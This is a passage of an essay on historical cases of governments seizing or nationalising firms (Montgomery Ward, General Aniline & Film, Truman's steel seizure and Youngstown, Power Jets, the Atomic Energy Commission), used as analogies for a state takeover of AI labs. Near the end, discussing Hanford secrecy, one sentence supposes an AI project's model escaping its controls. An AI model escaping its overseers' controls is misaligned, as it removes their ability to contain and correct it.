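Roosevelt signed the order on 25 April 1944 and assigned it to the Department of Commerce. Officials, marshals and several dozen soldiers went to the Chicago headquarters. Avery would not leave his office, so on 27 April two soldiers carried him out, and newspapers across the country ran a photograph of it on their front pages. About 60 per cent of Americans told Gallup that the seizure was a mistake. The seizure was also not very effective, because Avery could run most of the business by telephone. The government withdrew less than two weeks after it arrived, once the workers had voted to keep their union.

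Avery still refused the union's terms, and strikes broke out again in December. This time Roosevelt sent the Army, over the objections of the War Department, which did not want to run a mail-order business. The Army took properties in nine cities, impounded the company's records and dismissed store managers and senior supervisors. Fairchild and Grossman record that it also had to take over sites with no labour dispute, because the rest of the business could not operate without them. A government that seized only the research division of an AI company would probably have to take over its data centres and payroll for the same reason.

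A district court ruled the seizure of Montgomery Ward illegal but let the Army stay while the government appealed. For months the Army did little about the union's demands because it feared harming the government's case. In June 1945 a divided appeals court decided that "production" included handling and transporting goods, so the statute covered the company. The government returned the company on 18 October 1945, after the war had ended, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case as moot without ruling on the question. By then most of the union's demands were in force.

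### General Aniline & Film, 1942–1965

General Aniline & Film was closer to an AI lab than any of these firms, because much of its value was in chemical research and patents. It made dyes, chemicals and photographic film. The German chemical company IG Farben set it up in 1929, and American officials believed IG Farben still controlled it through a Swiss holding company. In February 1942 the Treasury took more than 90% of its shares under the Trading with the Enemy Act, which covers enemy property in wartime. This was nationalisation rather than seizure, since the government acquired the shares. The same law would not apply to a company with American owners.

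The Treasury had removed five German-born executives the month before. The government now chose the directors and, through them, the managers. Critics complained for years that it handed out the posts as political favours. Jack Frye, who had run the airline TWA, was the company's president from 1947 to 1955.

Research continued. Before the war, the company had relied heavily on IG Farben's laboratories in Germany. Cut off from them, it set up its own central research laboratory in Easton, Pennsylvania, and brought out an American-made colour film. These were real achievements for a firm that had just lost its parent and several of its leaders, but it remained well behind Kodak in film and Du Pont in chemicals, as it had been before. The effect of state ownership on its performance is hard to separate from other causes, because a dispute over who owned the shares also made it difficult to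 raise money for expansion.

The Swiss holding company, later known as Interhandel, sued for the shares in 1948. It said it had cut its ties with IG Farben before the war and was therefore a neutral owner. The Supreme Court heard the case and sent it back to the lower courts, and Switzerland took a parallel claim to the International Court of Justice. The two sides settled in 1963. In March 1965 the government sold its shares for about $329 million and gave Interhandel roughly $120 million of the proceeds.

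The United States had by then owned the company for 23 years, almost 20 of them in peacetime. A president can end a seizure by recalling the officers and returning control to the owners, but to end state ownership the government must find a buyer and settle the old owners' claims. If a company's main product became obsolete within months, a delay of even two or three years would destroy most of the company's value to a buyer.

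### Truman takes the steel mills

By 1952 the United States was fighting in Korea, although Congress had not declared war. The steelworkers' union wanted higher wages, but the companies would not agree without a larger price increase than the government, which was trying to hold down inflation, would allow. The union had put off a strike for 99 days while a federal wage board studied the dispute. The board's proposals satisfied the union but not the companies, and the union called a national strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April.

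A few hours before the deadline, Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer asked the company presidents to stay on as operating managers for the United States. Truman reported to Congress the next morning and again 12 days later, and said it could reject the seizure, but Congress took no action.

Truman did not rely on any particular statute. The Smith–Connally Act had expired, and he passed over three laws that he might have used:

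- The Selective Service Act of 1948 let the president place compulsory orders for military goods and seize a plant that failed to fill them. Sawyer's department had placed no such orders with the mills.
- The Defense Production Act of 1950 let the government acquire property through condemnation, a legal process for compulsory purchase. The administration called this "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". The act has since lost that power.
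- The Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 let a court suspend a strike for up to 80 days but did not provide for seizure. While drafting it, the House had rejected an amendment to allow seizures by more than three to one.

The companies sued. On 30 April a district judge ordered the government to give up the mills, and the workers walked out, but an appeals court suspended the order the same day. The Supreme Court took the case on 3 May. It let the government keep the mills for the time being but barred any wage rise. Talks at the White House had been going well, but the companies lost their reason to settle once the government could no longer raise wages.

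On 2 June, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black, who wrote the main opinion, held that a president's power to seize property must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither gave Truman that power. Command of the armed forces did not allow him to take private property to stop a labour dispute at home. By setting a policy and ordering officials to carry it out, Truman had in effect made a law, which only Congress can do.

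The six justices agreed on the result but not fully on the reasons. Justice William Douglas argued that a seizure is a taking, for which the government owes compensation, and that since only Congress can raise the money, only Congress can authorise the taking. Justice Tom Clark thought that a president has wide powers in a grave emergency, but only where Congress has not laid down a procedure. He also doubted that the lawful procedure was too slow. In the First World War the government had seized the gun-maker Smith & Wesson about a week after giving it a compulsory order, and another firm on the same day.

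The ruling was narrower than the vote suggests. A president who could show that Congress had never dealt with the kind of emergency he faced might have won Clark's vote, and perhaps others.

### Jackson's three categories

Lawyers now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion than on Black's opinion. The Robert H. Jackson Center's *The Three-Part Framework, Jackson's Youngstown Opinion* calls it the "gold standard" for analysing executive power, and although the centre exists to promote his legacy, few lawyers would disagree. Jackson argued that a president's power to act on a subject depends on what Congress has done about it.

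| What Congress has done | What the president can rely on | A seizure that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised the action, openly or by implication | His own powers plus everything Congress can delegate | The railways in 1917 |
| Neither granted nor denied the power | His own powers only, in a "zone of twilight" where Congress may share authority | Arguably, the factories that Roosevelt seized before Pearl Harbor |
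| Shown that it is against the action | His own powers minus any that Congress has over the subject | The steel mills in 1952 |

If Congress has authorised a seizure, the courts presume it is lawful and the owner has to show otherwise. If Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it, Jackson expected the outcome to depend more on events than on legal theory. A president who acts against the will of Congress can win only if the Constitution gives him alone power over the matter.

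The government admitted that no statute authorised Truman's steel order. Congress had passed three laws on how to obtain military supplies or deal with a dangerous strike, and Truman had followed none of them. The order could therefore be lawful only if the president had a power to seize strike-bound factories that Congress could not restrict.

Jackson did not think Truman's role as commander in chief gave him power over the steel industry. The Constitution puts the president in command of the armed forces, but it leaves Congress to raise and supply them. If sending troops to Korea let Truman take over steel mills, any president could gain control of the economy by starting a conflict abroad. Jackson also rejected a general emergency power. He suspected that such powers "would tend to kindle emergencies", and pointed to Germany between the wars, where governments suspended basic rights more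 than 250 times in 13 years before Hitler abolished them. Congress could grant emergency powers quickly when they were necessary, and by 1939 the Attorney General had counted 99 already in law.

As Attorney General in June 1941, Jackson had defended Roosevelt's seizure of a North American Aviation plant in California, although the seizure order cited no specific statute. In the 1952 steel case, he argued that the earlier seizure was different because the aircraft company had binding defence contracts, the plant was full of government property, the strikers had broken their union's agreement, and the owners had all but consented. Those are real differences, but his 1941 argument that a president has a duty to keep defence production going would also have supported Truman's seizure of the steel mills.

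The framework's weakness is that someone has to decide what Congress wanted. Congress had never forbidden the president to seize a steel mill, but it had voted against giving him a general power to seize strike-bound plants. Jackson, Frankfurter and others treated that vote as a refusal, though a judge could also read it as a decision to leave the question open.

### Vinson's dissent and the strike

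Chief Justice Fred Vinson read it in roughly that way. Writing also for Justices Stanley Reed and Sherman Minton, he began with the emergency, which he thought his colleagues had ignored. American forces had suffered more than 108,000 casualties in Korea. The Secretary of Defense had sworn that stopping the mills would cut weapons production immediately. Military goods used 84 per cent of the output of certain alloy steels, ammunition used 35 per cent of another kind of steel, and there were no large stocks to draw on. The companies had not disputed any of this.

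Vinson then cited earlier seizures as evidence that Congress and the courts had long accepted such a power. Abraham Lincoln seized railway and telegraph lines in the Civil War without a statute, and Congress backed him months later. Roosevelt took three defence plants before Pearl Harbor, and several more firms and the coal mines before the Smith–Connally Act was passed.

Vinson claimed only a limited power for the president. Congress had ordered a military build-up and a programme to control inflation. He argued that a steel strike would have wrecked the build-up, and that letting the companies raise prices to avert one would have damaged the inflation programme. Truman had seized the mills to preserve both until Congress could decide what to do, much as a judge freezes a dispute until the court can hear it. Truman had also told Congress at once and promised to obey it. Vinson mocked the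 idea that the president could only send Congress a message and wait, calling it a "messenger-boy concept" of the office.

Frankfurter reviewed much of the same history and found far less support for seizures without a statute. Wilson had acted under statutes, or believed he had. Most of Roosevelt's early seizures either came after Congress had declared war or were backed by a law. That left three comparable cases, all in the second half of 1941, which were too few to establish a custom. Since 1916 Congress had also passed at least 16 laws allowing seizures, all with limits, which would have been largely unnecessary if presidents already had the power. Frankfurter's argument is stronger than Vinson's. Waxman and Weitzman add that Vinson read too much into a congressional report on Montgomery Ward, which had left the constitutional question open, and that he had advised Biddle on those seizures.

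Vinson's point about speed is harder to answer. Congress had almost eight weeks to approve the seizure, forbid it or set conditions, and did none of them. Jackson admitted the problem when he wrote that "only Congress itself can prevent power from slipping through its fingers". In an emergency that developed over days rather than weeks, a president might well act before the courts ruled, as Truman had.

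Truman returned the mills at once, and about 560,000 steelworkers went on strike. The strike lasted 53 days, until 24 July 1952, when the union settled on much the same terms it had proposed four months earlier. Truman never used the Taft–Hartley Act, the one law designed for a national strike, even though he had called a shutdown an immediate danger to the troops. Congress had passed the act over his veto, and he blamed the companies for the dispute.

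## Power Jets: Britain nationalises its jet-engine start-up, 1944

Power Jets was a small British company that developed Frank Whittle's jet engine. The government bought it in 1944 and turned it into a research station two years later. Unlike the American seizures, which were mostly temporary and mostly involved established industries, this was a permanent takeover of a research company in a new field.

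A jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and expels the hot gas backwards, which pushes the aircraft forwards. The escaping gas also spins a turbine that drives the compressor. Whittle, a Royal Air Force (RAF) officer, had the idea in 1929. The Air Ministry told him that no available material could stand the heat and stress.

### A company that ran on public money

In 1935 two former RAF officers, Ralph Williams and J. C. B. Tinling, offered to find investors in return for a quarter of the rights each. The investment bank O. T. Falk put in the first £2,000, and the company began work in 1936.

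The state had some control over Power Jets from the outset. Whittle (1945) explained in a lecture that the Air Ministry was a shareholder because he held part of his shares in trust for it. According to Hansard (1944), the record of debates in Parliament, he also needed the air minister's consent to sell any rights in the invention, and the Crown could use it free of charge. Whittle remained on RAF pay. His agreement limited him to six hours a week at the company, but he worked there full time.

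Private money soon ran short. *Power Jets a brief resumé*, a chronology sympathetic to Whittle, records that the bank said in March 1937 it could not provide more than £5,000. The first engine ran a month later. By June 1938 the company had £1,200 left, and the Official Secrets Act made it hard to approach new investors. In mid-1939, after a successful 20-minute test, the state began to pay all the bills. Its spending on Power Jets rose from £12,000 that year to £523,000 in 1942. By the end of 1943 it had spent about £1.3 million, more than 60 times the private investment, according to *World War to Cold War* (Nahum, 2002), a thesis based on company and government papers.

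### Larger firms get the designs

Power Jets had 25 employees in January 1940 and could not mass-produce engines. That spring the ministry chose the car maker Rover as the main producer and decided to limit Power Jets to research. Whittle's engine first flew on 15 May 1941, for 17 minutes. Rover was to build a larger version, the W.2, but Power Jets had not finished designing it, and the test engines kept failing.

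The two companies quarrelled constantly. Power Jets suspected Rover of trying to establish itself in the post-war jet business. In 1942 Power Jets learned that Rover had been redesigning the engine in secret, with encouragement from the ministry's head of engine development. Whittle's layout reversed the airflow twice between the compressor and the turbine, and Rover had straightened it, which wasted less power and made the engine easier to build. Whittle asked for an inquiry into the ministry officials' judgement and experience.

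Rolls-Royce took over Rover's jet work in early 1943 and soon adopted the straight-through layout. By then de Havilland had designed its own jet engine at the ministry's request, with full access to Power Jets' data, and had it working in under two years. In March 1943, when Rover's engines were still restricted to taxiing trials, de Havilland engines powered the first flight of the Meteor, the fighter for which Whittle had designed the W.2.

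The government had also sent an engine and a set of drawings to General Electric in the United States. In Britain, all the firms working on jets had shared their findings through a committee since 1941, leaving the question of patents until after the war. Nahum credits the committee with much of the speed at which Rolls-Royce and de Havilland caught up. Power Jets therefore lost its exclusive knowledge well before the government nationalised it.

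### Cripps's terms

In December 1942 Sir Wilfrid Freeman, chief executive of the Ministry of Aircraft Production, proposed that Rolls-Royce take over Power Jets. The ministry had no way to force one private company to sell to another, and the two companies could not agree on what Power Jets' assets were worth.

In April 1943 Whittle wrote to the minister, Sir Stafford Cripps, proposing that the state nationalise the whole jet-engine industry. He argued that the only private investors to have taken a risk were the shareholders of Power Jets, who had put in about £23,000. The state had spent some £2 million and would be the main customer. The firms had also shared so much that it would be almost impossible to work out who owned which feature. In October Cripps told Whittle that he would nationalise only Power Jets. This was arguably the worst outcome for Whittle, because his company would lose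 its independence while the competitors that had received its designs kept theirs.

Historians disagree about how much the letter mattered. David Edgerton, a historian of the British state and its technology, thinks it had some influence. Nahum doubts that it was decisive, because officials were tired of fighting with the company and Cripps wanted a national research centre. But the expert advice he cites on such a centre dates from August 1943, four months after Whittle wrote the letter.

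Cripps did not need a new law. The state owned the company's factory at Whetstone and could take it back, and it could use wartime powers to move the staff to a new government company. That would have left the directors with little but their patents. According to Hansard, Cripps told the Commons in April 1944 that Power Jets "would perforce remain inactive" until the fighting ended, and that he had therefore offered to buy it outright.

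On 1 December 1943 he told the directors that the Treasury would not pay more than £100,000. The ministry refused to let an arbitrator set the price, and in January the directors reluctantly accepted about £135,500. Nahum records that the two sides could not agree on a valuation but does not say what figure the directors had wanted. Williams and Tinling received about £46,800 each, and the outside investors got back just over three times what they had put in. Whittle received nothing from the sale because he had already given his shares to the state, though by 1948 the government had awarded him £100,000 for the invention.

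Some shareholders objected. Lawyers for one complained that the directors had sold just as Whittle's work had given the company an "almost unlimited value". An MP asked whether it was fair to decide the matter while one small investor was a prisoner of the Japanese. Cripps replied that this was a question of company law, and that the purchase was "not a policy" but "a specific case", according to Hansard.

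The government's main argument was that Power Jets would have gone bankrupt without public money. That is almost certainly true, but the state had helped to make the company dependent. Secrecy had put off investors, the company had agreed not to seek money abroad, and the ministry had passed the company's designs to competitors. Investors who tripled their money over seven or eight years earned roughly 15 per cent a year, which would be good for an ordinary share but is modest for an early stake in the jet engine.

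### From state company to research station

The new company, Power Jets (Research and Development) Ltd, began work on 28 April 1944. Cripps merged it with the turbine department of the Royal Aircraft Establishment, the government's aeronautical laboratory at Farnborough. Senior scientists there disliked the change too, and one of them, William Hawthorne, later called it "a great tragedy" for the laboratory.

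Cripps does not seem to have wanted to punish Whittle's team. In its first year the nationalised company grew from 1,086 employees to 1,327 and spent about £600,000 on experiments. Whittle stayed as chief technical adviser, and Williams and Tinling joined the new board.

The dispute was over what Power Jets could build. Cripps's directive, which Lord Sherwood read to the House of Lords in June 1944, allowed it to make prototypes and small batches of engines "so as to carry development up to the production stage". According to Hansard, Sherwood also promised in that speech that the government would not compete with industry. Whittle wanted to develop each engine until it was ready for production and then hand it to a manufacturer. Rolls-Royce and de Havilland did not want to build to another firm's designs, and threatened to stop collaborating. Rolls-Royce could do without Whittle, and in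 October 1944 it ran the Nene, then the most powerful jet engine in the world, six months after starting the project.

By early 1946 Cripps had left the ministry, and the government decided to turn the company into a civil-service laboratory, the National Gas Turbine Establishment. The change took effect on 1 July. The Minister of Supply, John Wilmot, told the Commons that the establishment would confine itself to "fundamental research and development" and leave manufacture to industry (Hansard, 1946).

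Whittle had resigned in January because he "disagreed with the policy required of, and imposed on the company", as Evening Star's *Jet Propulsion* (1946) reported. Sixteen of the engineers also resigned. One MP said they would not be "bossed about by non-technical civil servants". Wilmot regretted their departure but was confident that he could find enough staff. The sixteen were little more than one per cent of the workforce, but they included some of the people who knew most about Whittle's engines.

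### Whether nationalisation broke up the team

Whittle's supporters argue that the government dismantled the team that had made the jet engine work. They can point to two of his more advanced projects, which stopped when the state withdrew its support after the takeover, as the University of Cambridge's *A Simplified Chronology of Early Turbojet Development* records. One of them, the LR1, had a large fan at the front, as most airliner engines do today. No one can know whether Whittle's team would have made it work in the 1940s, when materials and methods were barely good enough for simpler jets.

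The timing of the resignations suggests that state ownership alone did not drive the engineers away. Most stayed for almost two years after the purchase and left once it was clear they would not build engines to their own designs. Whittle had asked for state ownership, though of the whole industry rather than Power Jets alone. In 1940, when the company was still private, the ministry had already tried to restrict it to research, and could do so because the ministry was its only customer.

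Other historians think there was less to lose. Hermione Giffard's *Making Jet Engines in World War II* examines how Britain, Germany and the United States put jet engines into production. According to Russell's review of the book, she concludes that nobody stole industrial leadership from Power Jets, because it lacked the manufacturing expertise to lead. Designers had to learn from the people who made the engines, so a firm that left production to others would learn slowly. In her thesis, *The development and production of turbojet aero-engines*, Giffard argues that the jet engine came out of the existing aircraft-engine industry rather than from outside it.

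Nahum is harsher. He thinks officials indulged Whittle for too long and should have moved the work to an established firm sooner. Some of his best evidence comes from one of Whittle's engineers, G. B. R. Fielden, who called the idea of Power Jets at the centre of the post-war industry "a total illusion". Fielden admired Whittle's talent and had no obvious reason to side with the ministry, although he was speaking almost 40 years later.

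This account can understate Power Jets' contribution. A critical review of Giffard's thesis, published by the IMechE (the British mechanical engineers' institution), argues that the founding of Power Jets prompted Farnborough to begin serious work on jet engines. The journalist E. Colston Shepherd pointed out in 1946 that Rolls-Royce also started from what Whittle's team had learned. In *Whittle's Team Leave Jet Engine Industry*, he called the outcome a personal tragedy for the engineers but thought that a private Power Jets, keeping its monopoly, would have advanced the technology more slowly.

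The state also funded the private engine firms. Cripps told Parliament that they were developing their engines under government contract, "with facilities largely supplied by the Government" (Hansard). Public funding continued after the war, and Edgerton estimates that by 1951 the Ministry of Supply was spending £110 million a year on research and development, the largest such programme Britain had ever funded. Rolls-Royce therefore had public money, its own factories and experienced production engineers, while the state's research company had only public money and a good laboratory.

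The evidence mostly supports Giffard and Nahum on production. By 1944 Rolls-Royce and de Havilland could design and build better engines without Whittle, and British jet engines sold well for decades afterwards. Whittle's supporters have a stronger case on research. The new establishment worked on gas turbines for half a century, but it had lost people who were good at turning new ideas into complete engines, and the government had given them little reason to stay.

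### How far Power Jets resembles an AI lab

Power Jets depended on a few experts, as a frontier lab does, and governments saw its technology as important to national security. Jet engines also improved quickly. The Nene ran within six months of the takeover and was more powerful than anything Power Jets had built. A new AI model can similarly displace an older one within months.

The state paid for more than 98% of Power Jets' work, whereas private capital has built the frontier labs. An American president therefore could not argue, as Cripps did, that the public had already paid for nearly everything. The labs also have paying customers and, in some cases, valuations close to a trillion dollars, while Power Jets had one customer and no commercial product. The labs employ thousands of people, many more than Power Jets did before the takeover.

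Cripps's strongest threat was to take back the Whetstone factory, which he could do because the state had built it. That threat would not work against AI labs either, because private companies own the labs' data centres.

Cripps also bought one firm and left its competitors in private hands. Engineers who disliked the takeover could look for work elsewhere in a growing industry, and the competitors could refuse to rely on a state-owned designer. A government that took over a single AI lab would face both problems, and the lab's researchers would probably find it even easier to leave. Whittle's plan to nationalise every firm would have avoided both problems within Britain, but it would have put Rolls-Royce, which was about to overtake him, under the same ministry that had managed the W.2 badly.

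## The American state monopoly on atomic energy, 1942–1974

The United States built its atomic industry from scratch, whereas Britain, in the same years, bought Power Jets after the company's engine had already flown. In 1946 Congress banned anyone but the federal government from owning the American industry's main plants and materials. Private firms gained a share of the industry from 1954, but until 1975 one federal agency made the bombs, promoted nuclear power and judged whether reactors were safe.

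### How the Manhattan Project worked

The Manhattan Project, the secret programme that built the first atomic bombs, grew out of civilian research. In 1942 Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime science office, arranged for the Army to take over engineering, purchasing and the choice of sites. *The Manhattan Project*, an official history, records that the proposed 1943 budget gave about $54 million to the Army's engineers and about $30 million to the scientists for university research and pilot plants. The Army's commander, Leslie Groves, was appointed on 17 September 1942, according to a chronology from the American Institute of Physics.

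Groves gave the orders, but most of the people on the project worked for contractors. The University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, where J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the design of the bombs. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium factory at Hanford, in Washington State. The government owned the sites and paid the costs, while contractors hired the staff and managed the work. Most American national laboratories still work this way, which lets the government use contractors' managers and pay scientists more than civil-service salaries.

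Building the bomb took large-scale industry as well as physics. The Nuclear Museum notes that DuPont had to scale up Enrico Fermi's experimental reactor by a factor of thousands, without time for rigorous testing or a long-running pilot plant. Well over 600,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project, according to the National Park Service's *Science & Engineering of the Manhattan Project*. Los Alamos accounted for about 4 per cent of the spending. The historian Stanley Goldberg argues in *Groves and the Scientists* (1995) that Groves understood the importance of the industrial work better than later writers, who have tended to credit the scientists.

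Groves also told people only what their own work required. Many first learned what they had been making when the radio reported the bombing of Hiroshima. Secrecy annoyed the scientists, but *The Manhattan Project* explains that it let Groves make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics, as long as the White House supported him.

Secrecy could also be dangerous. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that workers at Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee, were storing enriched uranium in water without knowing that water makes a chain reaction easier to start, because the Army had kept the physics from them. Los Alamos had to insist on explaining the physics to them before the plant could make its storage safe.

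The secrecy did not keep out spies either. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was close to a copy. Limiting each worker's access to information does little against a spy who is one of the few people with a reason to know the whole design. Aschenbrenner wants a state project mainly to keep secrets from foreign spies. Army guards and background checks failed to do that in this case, although they may have prevented other thefts.

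People who call for a Manhattan Project for AI usually have its speed in mind, and the project is good evidence that a government can build quickly by hiring capable companies. It provides almost no evidence about whether officials could take over a working company against its owners' wishes and keep its staff. No company sold atomic energy in 1942, so Groves had no shareholders to buy out and no customers to keep supplied. Apart from farmland, the government took little private property. It paid DuPont and other firms to build something new, and scientists left their universities because of the war. The project is therefore a closer precedent for a large programme of contracts, as the U.S.-China commission proposed in 2024, than for Ackerman's confiscation.

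### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

After the war Congress had to decide who would control the new industry. War Department lawyers drafted the May–Johnson bill, and Groves and Bush testified for it in October 1945. Many of the project's scientists lobbied against it because it set harsh penalties for breaches of secrecy and would have let serving officers run the programme. Senator Brien McMahon introduced an alternative bill for civilian control. Congress strengthened the secrecy rules in McMahon's bill after Canada uncovered a Soviet spy ring, and the House passed it by 265 votes to 79, according to the encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. President Truman signed it on 1 August 1946.

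The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The president appointed its five members, subject to Senate confirmation, and they could not hold any other job. The armed forces kept a good deal of influence. A military officer had to head the AEC's weapons division, and a military committee could appeal against the AEC's decisions to the Secretaries of War and the Navy, who could take the appeal to the president. The AEC could make bombs only with the president's consent, which he had to renew at least once a year.

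The AEC took ownership of all fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, including any made in future. Existing owners would get just compensation. The AEC also became the only lawful owner of plants that made the material. Research facilities were exempt if they were too small to produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. This exemption resembles the size thresholds in some proposals for regulating AI. Private owners could still mine uranium, but they needed a licence to sell what they mined.

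Congress also regulated inventions and information. It abolished patents on inventions useful only for making fissile material or atomic weapons, again with compensation, and required inventors to report such discoveries to the AEC, usually within 60 days. It defined "restricted data" as "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", along with data on producing fissile material and using it for power. Such information was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, and stayed secret unless the AEC decided that publication would do no harm. The rule applied even to a scientist working at home with private money. Passing on restricted data with intent to injure the United States could carry the death penalty. Anyone who needed access through a contract or licence first had to undergo an FBI investigation.

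The AEC took over the Army's plants, laboratories and contracts in January 1947. According to the Nuclear Museum, one AEC member said Congress had never before given a peacetime agency "such sweeping authority". The secrecy rules also shut out allies. Britain had contributed scientists and research to the bomb but could no longer get the results, and in 1947 it began building its own bomb. A government that took over AI labs under similar rules might push friendly countries to start rival programmes.

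### Where the money went

The AEC spent most of its budget on weapons and the material for them. Its accounts for the year to June 1954 show the following costs for production and research.

| Activity | Cost in millions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium, plutonium and other nuclear materials | $415.9 | 53% |
| Weapons | $218.8 | 28% |
| Reactor development | $84.9 | 11% |
| Physical research | $39.3 | 5% |
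| Biology and medicine | $24.9 | 3% |

Even the reactor figure included military work, such as engines for submarines and aircraft. The AEC spent $12.6 million on security investigations, half as much as it spent on biology and medicine. The accounts have no separate line for reactor safety.

The Cold War explains most of the Atomic Energy Commission's focus on weapons, and a private industry with the same military customer would also have made them. But the commission had no other income to give it a reason to do civilian work, and nobody else could lawfully do that work on any scale. The weapons programme expanded the American stockpile from about 300 warheads in 1950 to 31,255 in 1967.

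### Private firms return, 1954

Congress loosened the monopoly for much the same reason it had created it. Britain and the Soviet Union were working on civilian reactors, and AEC commissioner Thomas Murray warned in 1953 of a "nuclear power race". *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) explains that the country had no urgent need for the electricity. Officials feared losing prestige and influence to the Soviet Union, and wanted to show that atomic energy had peaceful uses. Companies had also told Congress that they could not develop reactors while the technical information was secret.

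The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let private companies build and own reactors under licence, gave them access to technical data and allowed ordinary patents on civilian inventions. The government kept its monopoly on weapons. It also still owned the fuel and lent it to the companies, giving up its monopoly on fuel only in 1964. Holl, Anders and Buck (1985) note in *The United States' Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* that the law also allowed more co-operation with allies.

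Nuclear plants would cost far more than coal plants and might have accidents, so the AEC encouraged companies to build them by offering free research in its laboratories, fixed subsidies and seven years without charges for the use of fuel. By August 1955 five power companies or groups of companies had announced plans to build reactors. Democrats on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the 18-member congressional panel that oversaw the AEC, thought this too slow. In 1956 they proposed that the government build six pilot plants itself, but narrowly lost. Congress might similarly press a national AI project to move faster if it believed that China was catching up.

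### Hanford and the Green Run

Hanford dissolved used reactor fuel in acid to extract the plutonium, which released radioactive iodine through tall chimneys. Iodine-131 collects in the thyroid and can cause cancer. It has a half-life of eight days, so most of it decays if operators leave the fuel to cool for a few months. During the war they did not wait that long. From 1944 to 1947 Hanford released nearly 685,000 curies (a unit of radioactivity) of iodine-131, according to ACHRE, a committee that President Clinton set up in 1994 to investigate radiation experiments and secret releases. The National Academies' *Objectives and Goals of HEDR* explains that an earlier estimate of 400,000 curies was made without knowledge of some plant records in storage.

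At first, the AEC did much better on safety than the Army had. Its advisers concluded in 1947 that wartime risks were no longer justified. By 1949, longer cooling times and filters had cut daily iodine emissions by a factor of 1,000. This safety gain came under state ownership, without a lawsuit or an outside regulator.

On the night of 2–3 December 1949, the government deliberately suspended Hanford's emission controls. The Air Force wanted to practise detecting Soviet plutonium factories by the gases they gave off, but Hanford's filters now worked so well that aircraft could not detect its emissions more than two miles away. The plant therefore processed "green" fuel, which had cooled for 16 days instead of the usual 90 to 100, and left its filters off. Given iodine-131's half-life, the fuel probably contained at least 600 times as much of it as usual.

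About 8,000 curies of iodine escaped in what became known as the Green Run. The National Park Service compares this with about 15 curies from the Three Mile Island reactor accident in 1979. The total release, including other substances, was almost 28,000 curies, according to *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), by the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Unfavourable weather kept the plume over the area for days. Contamination on some nearby vegetation was 400 times the level that the authorities then considered safe for livestock over the long term.

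ACHRE judged the Green Run's effects on public health to be quite limited, and the test accounted for only about 1 per cent of Hanford's iodine releases in the peak years. But its planners could not have known that, because scientists had not yet discovered that the main danger came from milk, especially for children. Hanford's manager called the risk negligible but reported that his safety staff would resist a repeat. The test's intelligence value is doubtful, since a 1952 AEC report on detection methods mentions it only in a list.

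People living near Hanford did not learn of the Green Run until 1986. In 1946 a Hanford biologist posed as an agriculture official to measure iodine in farm animals, with two security agents to distract the farmers. In 1954 managers discussed closing parts of the Columbia River to fishing, but gave the public no figures or warnings. They feared bad publicity and thought the figures might let the Soviet Union work out how much plutonium Hanford was making. When a fact is both embarrassing and militarily useful, outsiders cannot tell why officials are hiding it. The same problem could arise if an AI project's model escaped its controls, because a report of the escape would embarrass the project and also show a rival how capable the model was.

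### Workers, patients and waste

The AEC was proud of its record on ordinary accidents. It estimated that having lower injury rates than other industries and federal agencies saved $4.5 million in compensation and medical costs in 1954. DuPont's builders at the Savannah River plant in South Carolina worked 3.76 million hours without an injury. Fatal radiation accidents were rare. One Los Alamos physicist died in 1945 and another in 1946 after experiments with the same plutonium core, and three men died when a small Army reactor in Idaho exploded in 1961.

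Injury counts miss diseases that take decades to develop. In 2000 Congress set up a compensation scheme for weapons-site workers whose jobs had made them ill, and it has paid out more than $20 billion. Uranium miners had less protection. Health officials warned that radon gas was building up underground, but the AEC, which was in effect the industry's only customer, held that it had no authority over safety in private mines. Hundreds of miners later died of lung cancer.

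The state also experimented on people. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the Manhattan Project and then the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body excretes it and so set exposure limits for workers. Almost none of the patients knew what they were receiving. In 1947 an AEC official ordered that documents on human experiments stay secret if they might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments eventually identified about 4,000 government-sponsored radiation experiments from 1944 to 1974, many of which used harmless tracer doses. Classification made it easier to hide experiments done without consent, but state control did not create the practice, since private hospitals of the time also often failed to ask for consent.

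Waste turned out to be the largest cost. Hanford's staff had to deal with iodine because it escaped at once, but they could put most of the other waste in tanks and leave the problem for later. The site still has about 56 million gallons of it in 177 underground tanks, many of which have leaked. By 2020 the Department of Energy, the AEC's eventual successor, estimated that cleaning up the weapons sites and its other nuclear facilities would cost more than $500 billion. The AEC's 1954 balance sheet listed about $300 million in liabilities and had no entry for cleaning up the sites. Private companies also ignored such costs in the 1950s, but a regulator or a court could later force them to pay. The AEC regulated itself, and taxpayers would bear the cost either way.

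### Keeping the bombs under control

The AEC did better at keeping nuclear material and weapons from unauthorised people. It could give researchers fissile material only in amounts too small for a bomb, and had to take it back from anyone who broke the safety rules. No terrorist group is known to have obtained an American bomb or enough American material to make one. In the worst known case, in 1965, the AEC could not account for about 200 pounds of highly enriched uranium at a private company's plant in Pennsylvania, and nobody has established what happened to it.

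Under Truman the AEC also kept almost all of the stockpile in civilian hands, because officials feared that the armed forces might use it too soon. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains that from Eisenhower's presidency onwards the military held nearly all the weapons but still needed presidential authority to use them. In the 1960s the weapons laboratories began fitting coded locks, so that soldiers could not set off a bomb without a code.

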